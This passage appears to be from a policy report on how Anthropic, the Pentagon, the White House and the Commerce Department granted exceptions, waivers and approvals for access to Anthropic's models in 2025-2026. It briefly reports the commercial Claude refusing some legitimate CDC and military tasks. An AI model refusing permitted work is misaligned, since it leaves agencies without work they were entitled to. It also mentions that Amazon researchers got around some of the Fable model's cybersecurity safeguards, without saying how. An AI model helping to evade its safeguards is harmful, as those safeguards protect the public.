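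When an agency wants different terms, Anthropic weighs five factors: whether its models suit the proposed use, what legal powers the agency has, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, and how willing the agency is to engage in "ongoing dialogue" with Anthropic. The last factor gives the company a continuing role after the contract is signed, which the Pentagon came to resent.

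Anthropic alone judges whether the restrictions and safeguards in a contract are adequate. It doesn't publish a list of the agencies that have exceptions or what each may do, and its public text described the contracts poorly. The best account of them is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026, the terms for Pentagon users permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The help page mentions only the first and says the ban on malicious cyber operations remains. Few readers of the page would guess that the Pentagon had permission for offensive cyber operations, though Anthropic may consider a lawful military cyberattack offensive but not malicious.

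The help page also limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's safety policy for its less dangerous models. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. The page does not mention Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the limit applied to the Pentagon's contracts.

Anthropic has much less control over these customers than over the security firms in its verification programme. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring cannot block anything. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. The restrictions were purely contractual, and the Pentagon could have broken them without the company finding out.

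A contract does not necessarily change how a model behaves, so a permitted use can still fail if the customer has the wrong version of the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

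### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human input.

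On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic, which had been offering exceptions to its own rules, was now also asking for an exception to the Pentagon's. Hegseth's negotiators could hardly grant one without undermining a policy he had just announced.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits, on surveillance and weapons. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It said Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Better models could remove the concern about reliability, but they would make the concerns about surveillance more pressing.

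The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon says that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that its own policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." He offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic rejected the offer, saying the accompanying legal language let the military disregard the limits.

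If the law already forbids what Anthropic wanted to forbid, a contractual ban adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions, and Anthropic would lose little protection by giving it up as long as the law stays the same. Congress or the Pentagon can change a law or policy without the supplier's consent, but a contract stays in force. A contractual limit also gives the supplier a reason to ask questions and a right to complain.

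The Pentagon already disliked such questions. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked the software company Palantir about Claude's part in the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern. The court record shows that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon, apparently about the same episode, that he had no objection to the use. Even so, Michael later cited the questioning as one reason to consider the company a risk.

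### The missile hypothetical

At a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons.

People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael later said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that Amodei suggested asking permission to intercept missiles "patently false". He said every version of the company's proposed contract had allowed missile defence and similar uses.

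The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound. Amodei could have suggested a call in conversation while his lawyers' drafts already permitted missile defence. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage restrictions, but she did not have to decide exactly what Amodei said at the meeting.

Whoever is right about the meeting, a telephone call would be a bad way to approve missile defence. An officer with a few minutes to act would have to find someone at Anthropic with authority to agree. That person would need to know what was happening, and much of the information would be classified. The call would also delay the response without improving the decision, since nobody would refuse to let the military shoot down missiles aimed at a city.

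Anthropic's permission might not have affected what Claude did. Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from using a deployed model, so an officer could have gone ahead without permission and left any legal dispute for later. If the model itself had refused the task, permission would not have helped, because Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model and has to train a replacement. The military would have to find and correct such refusals in tests before an attack.

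Case-by-case approval is more realistic when there is time to consider a request. Microsoft handled the Israeli government's requests this way after the Hamas attack, so a supplier can make such decisions during a crisis. Setting up a new programme to analyse data about Americans would normally take longer than responding to a missile attack, so Anthropic could review the proposal in advance if the Pentagon were willing to share it.

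For weapons, an exception agreed in advance is clearly better than a call during an attack. Officers would know beforehand that they could use Claude against incoming missiles, and engineers could test it for that job. But the agreement would still leave hard cases. An exception for "missile defense and similar uses" might cover shooting down a swarm of drones approaching a base. It is less clear whether it would cover striking the aircraft that launched them, or a ground launcher preparing to fire again. Each step makes the use less defensive, and the officer may have only minutes to decide whether the exception still applies.

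The contract could avoid the delay by letting the officer decide and requiring a review afterwards. But Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon's own report. The Pentagon would have to accept a supplier's questions about a finished operation, which it had found hard to tolerate in the Maduro case. A senior Pentagon official rejected the whole approach, telling Albergotti, "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception."

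### OpenAI's contract

On 27 February, the day the government banned Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to use ChatGPT. Reason reported that the contract allowed all lawful use but was "supposedly" subject to the same two restrictions Anthropic had wanted.

Both descriptions can be true if the restrictions repeat limits that already exist in law and Pentagon policy. Michael had offered Anthropic a similar arrangement. Such a contract needs no exceptions because officers follow rules that already govern them, so the supplier never has to decide whether a missile attack justifies an autonomous response.

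The weakness is that the Pentagon, as the customer, can change some of those rules. In June the President ordered it to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. If a supplier's restriction only refers to whatever Pentagon policy is in force, a policy change can loosen the restriction without anyone amending the contract. A contract could prevent this by fixing the rules as they stood at signing, but the Pentagon would then be accepting a limit beyond the law, which it refused to do for Anthropic.

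Amodei criticised OpenAI's deal in a memo to his employees, which The Information later published. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the business that Anthropic was losing, so he was not a neutral judge.

Others objected to leaving such questions to any company. Albergotti cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set the terms for military AI, rather than leaving a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive to negotiate them. A law could bind every supplier and every future defence secretary. Americans' protection from AI surveillance would also no longer depend on which company won the contract. But legislation is slow, and the Pentagon was already using Claude.

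### The ban and the first exemption memo

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Writing in Reason, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called this a contradiction, since the Pentagon considered Claude vital to national defence and then a danger to it within the same week.

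Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The phase-out in effect gave the Pentagon a blanket exemption from the ban it had demanded. The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude within days, while the military used it in strikes on Iran, according to CBS News's sources.

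Other agencies seem to have had little flexibility. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorise a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited". This is a rare documented refusal, though the official who wrote it was applying a total ban and could not grant an exemption.

The Pentagon soon allowed exemptions from the ban, but only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) describes the 6 March memo that set the conditions, signed by the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. The work had to be mission-critical and directly support national security operations, with no viable alternative. The unit asking also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

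The memo gave all other Pentagon units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, starting with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. One of the first uses to end would therefore be one that Anthropic had said it was willing to allow. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify compliance by the 180-day deadline.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He said most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, since their software might, for example, contain open-source code from the company. The memo described exemptions for Pentagon units, so a contractor in this position would presumably have had to persuade the unit it worked for to apply for one.

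The "no viable alternative" test was easier to meet in March because Claude was then one of very few models available for classified work. But the Pentagon was close to agreements with other developers, and as their models arrived, a unit would find it harder to show that only Claude could do the job. It might still have a good argument if switching during an operation was dangerous, or if its computers could not run the other developers' models.

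In April the Pentagon replaced the March memo and changed the deadlines. By then a court had blocked part of the ban.

### Two laws and two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The first law, which governs defence procurement, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

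Judge Lin suspended the first designation and the wider ban on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including that the government had punished it for its public criticism. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo that Michael finished writing after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

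The procurement law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no record of which ones the Pentagon had considered. The Pentagon could have considered, for example, keeping Claude for office work while removing it from weapons. The law also gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated customers. A ban that stayed within the law would have needed fewer exemptions.

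Michael weakened the government's case on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, by sending Amodei new contract language and writing that "we are very close here". Lin found this difficult to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September two of its three judges upheld it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. In their view, the 2018 law did not require malice. They also cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They disagreed with Lin on free speech, concluding that Hegseth had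 acted because the negotiations failed.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the main argument for this result. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a supplier may endanger operations, even if it intends no sabotage, when it can cut off, change or attach conditions to technology the military depends on. A commander does need to know that a system will work, and it makes little difference to her whether it fails because of malice or a company's principles.

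But the argument applies to many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud provider would be a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off a customer that had not paid its bills. Almost any contract with conditions gives a supplier some power over access. If the government can treat those conditions as a security risk, suppliers have a strong reason to impose no restrictions, which would leave no exceptions to grant.

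Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

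### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While its lawyers defended the ban, the government was seeking access to Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving it to anyone outside the company, and on 17 April Amodei and the White House discussed working together. According to press reports that Anthropic filed in court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. Lin's March injunction had lifted the government-wide ban, so NASA did not need an exemption from it.

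The NSA case is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued supply to the agency. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos also ran on older chips. This seems to meet the March memo's requirement of "no viable alternative", but the report credits the decision to Wiles and mentions neither a Pentagon exemption nor a risk mitigation plan.

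The contract, which the two sides were still finalising, would reportedly bar the model from processing Americans' data and would not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A ban on processing Americans' data could be stricter than the ban on mass surveillance that the Pentagon had rejected. The White House reportedly wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies. If the report is right, Anthropic got a limit from the White House that it could not get from Hegseth, at least for one agency with an urgent need.

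Michael explained the difference to CNBC in May by saying that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and repair software flaws. An agency can want a model for defending networks and reject it for weapons without contradicting itself. It is harder for the agency to justify using a supplier's model on classified networks while arguing that the supplier might secretly manipulate its models.

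### The presidential memorandum on AI suppliers

On 5 June Trump signed a broader rule, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors.

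The memorandum does not name Anthropic or specify how many refusals make a pattern. It is also unclear whether a contract clause counts as the ability to prevent use. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, so it already complies if contract clauses do not count. If they do, any ban on a lawful military use would break the rule.

Agency heads may set up a process to waive the duty to end contracts. Waivers can cover urgent operations, testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other mission-critical work, with extra oversight and measures to reduce the risk. The table compares this process with the other two.

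| | Anthropic's exceptions | Pentagon memo, March 2026 | Presidential memorandum, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lifts | Parts of Anthropic's Usage Policy | The ban on Anthropic's products | The duty to end contracts with certain suppliers |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Not reported | Each agency, under its head's process |
| Main test | Adequate restrictions and safeguards | Mission-critical work with no viable alternative | Necessary for national security |
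| Time limit | None stated | None reported | One year |
| Reporting | None stated | None reported | Two White House advisers, within 30 days |

The one-year limit improves on the March memo because it should force someone to review the arrangement. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver or what it must show to do so. Agency heads must report each waiver in writing and cannot delegate this. That may discourage careless approvals, but the reports go to the President's own advisers for science and national security. The memorandum does not require agencies to tell Congress or the public.

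### The position in late 2026

In late November the second designation was still in force. Contractors whose agreements include the standard clauses under the 2018 law may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products for government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that whether this extends to general office tasks will depend on the case. A contractor that uses Claude to write both weapons software and its own payroll reports may therefore need legal advice about the payroll reports.

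On 20 November, the day after Anthropic began trading on the stock market, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that its terms did not allow weapons development or battlefield management. His complaint fits Anthropic's general policy better than its negotiating offer, which kept only two restrictions. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities." That does not rule out other uses, such as the NSA's work with Mythos, but he did not say whether any depended on an exemption.

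By then neither the Pentagon nor the press appears to have identified a unit that had received an exemption under the March memo or its replacement. The Pentagon may have granted some in secret, since the work would often be classified. It may also have needed to grant few, because units could keep using Claude during the phase-out without applying. Turner's flurry of requests may have arrived, but no count of applications, approvals or refusals has become public. The best-documented permission to keep using Anthropic's models was for the NSA, and it reportedly came from the White House.

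## Government approval of access to Anthropic's strongest models

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, other parts of the Trump administration began to influence who else could use the company's strongest models. The White House objected to new customers in April. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off access to two models, then authorised a limited group of American organisations to use one of them again.

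### The April objection

In April Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, raising the total from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. Anthropic declined to comment.

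Officials had a recent reason to worry about misuse, because a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Each new organisation given access would add accounts that someone could steal or share.

The objection about capacity concerned Anthropic's computing power, not whether the new companies were trustworthy. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials including the White House AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and its new supply deals would take time to help. The NSA was already using Mythos, so the government was judging other organisations' access while competing with them for the same capacity. Even a water company with excellent security could have been refused access because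 its use would have slowed down the NSA's.

The White House does not appear to have cited any legal power to stop the expansion. Anthropic still had reasons to listen, since the government was a customer and also its opponent in court over the Pentagon's ban. But on 2 June the company announced an expansion to about 200 organisations, many more than in the expansion the White House had opposed. Neither side has said publicly whether officials had changed their minds or Anthropic had found more capacity.

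### A voluntary order

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. A draft from May gave the government 90 days with each new model, and the final order reduced this to 30. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that many AI companies had wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly.

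The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.

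The government also helps to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The order does limit what agencies can do with the framework. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026) quotes section 3(c), under which nothing in the provision authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

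### From launch to shutdown and back

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a smaller group. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly then found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

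Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company described the weakness as narrow and said it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

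Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Checking passports at sign-up would not have solved this quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests come from customers' own software, such as a sales platform or a coding tool, and a foreign employee may be using it. The customer would have to know who made each request and block some of its own staff.

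GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026) relays a report that the shutdown also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, which they had been using to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks.

The two sides then negotiated for two weeks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again; Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites earlier reports that there were around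 100 of them.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his statement that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had added classifiers that blocked the reported technique in most cases. It also promised the government more access to models before release, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing common security standards.

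This settlement had some drawbacks for the general public. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model more restrictive in biology and programming. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would now go to a less capable model while it improved its classifiers.

### How export-control law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the goods and technical knowledge that Americans may send abroad. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". For example, giving secret chip designs to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting them to her home country.

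The bureau usually imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter of the product, often after taking public comments. The bureau can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig considers the June directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

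The letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had to apply for individual licences through the department's online portal, and the requirement would last until the bureau changed or cancelled it in another letter. In the terms used here, the licence requirement was the restriction and each licence would have been an exemption. However, the press accounts attribute the models' return to high-level talks and letters from Lutnick, and do not describe an ordinary licence application.

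Legal writers disagree about whether the department had the power to do this. The letter relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers exports that foreign military intelligence services might use, and on a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that these provisions fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter barred citizens of every foreign country unless they were lawful US residents. The letter also did not identify the military-intelligence uses that the department feared.

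A more basic problem is that using a model may not be an export. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not alone count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

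The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to the laborious work of reconstructing a program from object code. If the possibility of such reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable one either.

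Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. This reading avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive the answer. But the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

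The department's case is strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and much weaker for ordinary customers. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House considered the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such use.

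The question remains unsettled. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, reported that a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick on 18 June to justify the directive. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have no live dispute to decide.

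### Who chose the approved organisations

Lutnick signed the authorisation of 26 June, but the public does not know who drew up the list of approved organisations. Anthropic could have proposed names for officials to check, or the department could have chosen the organisations itself. The department did not announce how many it approved or what criteria it used.

"Operate and defend critical infrastructure" describes the group but does not set a standard for inclusion. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in early June, and many of those left out after 26 June could presumably have said that they also defended critical infrastructure. An excluded power company could not tell whether officials doubted its security, thought it unimportant or had never considered it.

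The approval process also had no announced way to appeal. Anthropic could negotiate because it had senior executives in Washington and a product the government wanted. Its customers had lost a tool they used but were not part of the talks. Foreign organisations had even less chance of being heard, since the authorisation covered only American ones.

The authorisation was selective, so it passes the first of this report's four tests. It lasted only four days before the department lifted the controls altogether, so nobody had to consider renewing it. It does much worse on documentation, because outsiders know the terms mainly from letters that journalists obtained, and the letters do not explain why some organisations received access and others did not.

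### The case for a fast letter

Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share it within hours, whereas a public rule can take months to issue. Officials may also have evidence that they can't disclose without helping attackers. If the government could act only through public rules, it might have to wait while criminals used a weakness it already understood.

According to Sacks, officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused a request to act. He said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. If he was right about the danger, going without two new models for 18 days was a small sacrifice. A letter is also easier to withdraw than a rule, so the department could end the controls as soon as it was satisfied.

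In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis allows that the government may have had a legitimate security concern and that its response may have been misguided or disproportionate. He rejects the theory that Washington was deliberately demonstrating a "kill switch" over Europe. The order barred Europeans along with every other nationality.

### The case against it

The main reason to want a better process is that Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. They gave incompatible descriptions of the same weakness, and no independent body had to examine it before millions of people lost access. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that the testers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She also thought the shutdown harmed national defence.

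CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, objects that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, and that the shutdown came within 24 hours of a company's complaint. CEPA calls the model "reviewed and cleared", but Anthropic says only that the governments helped test its safeguards, which is not approval. The framework for formal reviews did not exist yet. Still, officials had a chance to raise concerns before the launch, when fixing them would have disrupted far fewer people.

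Anthropic also warned that nobody can make a model impossible to trick. If one narrow weakness is enough reason to withdraw a model, officials could withdraw almost any model, and their choice could depend on their relationship with the developer. Before the June directive, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the government could use a role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

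Some evidence supports that concern. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the government did not single out Anthropic entirely, because it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month. Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request, which Sacks would say was because it had already refused a request.

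Strict controls may also send customers elsewhere. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that American restrictions on satellites, encryption and other technologies encouraged foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. Moonshot must already have been developing the model when the June controls began, so they can hardly have caused it, but the controls would have protected less once customers had that alternative. Reinsch doesn't conclude that governments should stop controlling technology. He thinks weak controls let dangerous technology reach adversaries, and that technical fixes never last.

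The need for speed justifies acting before a full hearing, but it does not explain why the government gave no written reasons during the following two weeks. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer their evidence within days, have an independent laboratory check it, and lift the suspension if the evidence did not hold up. Officials could show classified details to a judge without making them public.

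Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create a defined process with meaningful standards. So the company and some of the directive's critics object more to the lack of published standards than to government approval itself.

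### The government's role in late 2026

The government continued to influence access after it lifted the controls. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could receive new models early. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in programmes such as Glasswing. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a joint effort with companies to find and fix software flaws, and another source expected officials to use it to approve access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies alone decide their timing and scope.

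Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says it was supposed to set rules for confidentiality, security and insider risk while the government has a model, and to identify which trusted partners get early access. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The list of trusted partners is also secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

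This makes it hard for a company to apply. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about how the trusted-partner programme worked, although membership had become highly desirable. A small security firm can read Anthropic's requirements for its verification programme and decide whether it qualifies, but it cannot do this for the government's list.

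In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments.

Critics call the arrangement licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had already turned a voluntary programme into compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion in August. OpenAI's case is good evidence for this view. On 26 June, without a directive, OpenAI said it would show GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. It could legally have refused, but Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks after a refusal.

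Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can also use federal procurement to impose the mandate that the June order disclaims. An agency could, for example, buy only from developers that submit their models for review. Just Security raises the possibility that the government and a developer could agree to keep a covered model among trusted partners and never release it to the public. Only partners on an early-access list could then use the model.

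Anthropic's published terms mention a government review only for Specialized Access, the highest tier of its cybersecurity programme. The terms therefore do not support the claim that the government must approve every customer, although officials may see applications for the lower tiers privately.

The newer federal measures deal mainly with how developers control their own models. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperation with the companies over regulation. Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence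 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Officials met six of the companies on 3 December to set deadlines under the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for an independent board committee review by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find out whether a company's safeguards work, but none of the announced deadlines requires the government to publish how it chooses trusted partners.

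## Waivers for high-impact AI in US federal agencies

Most federal agencies follow rules that limit their use of AI, set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. An agency that uses high-impact AI must apply a set of safeguards or stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer waives a safeguard in writing. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They have reported hardly any waivers, but they have often decided that a system is not high-impact after all, which removes every safeguard and requires less explanation than a waiver.

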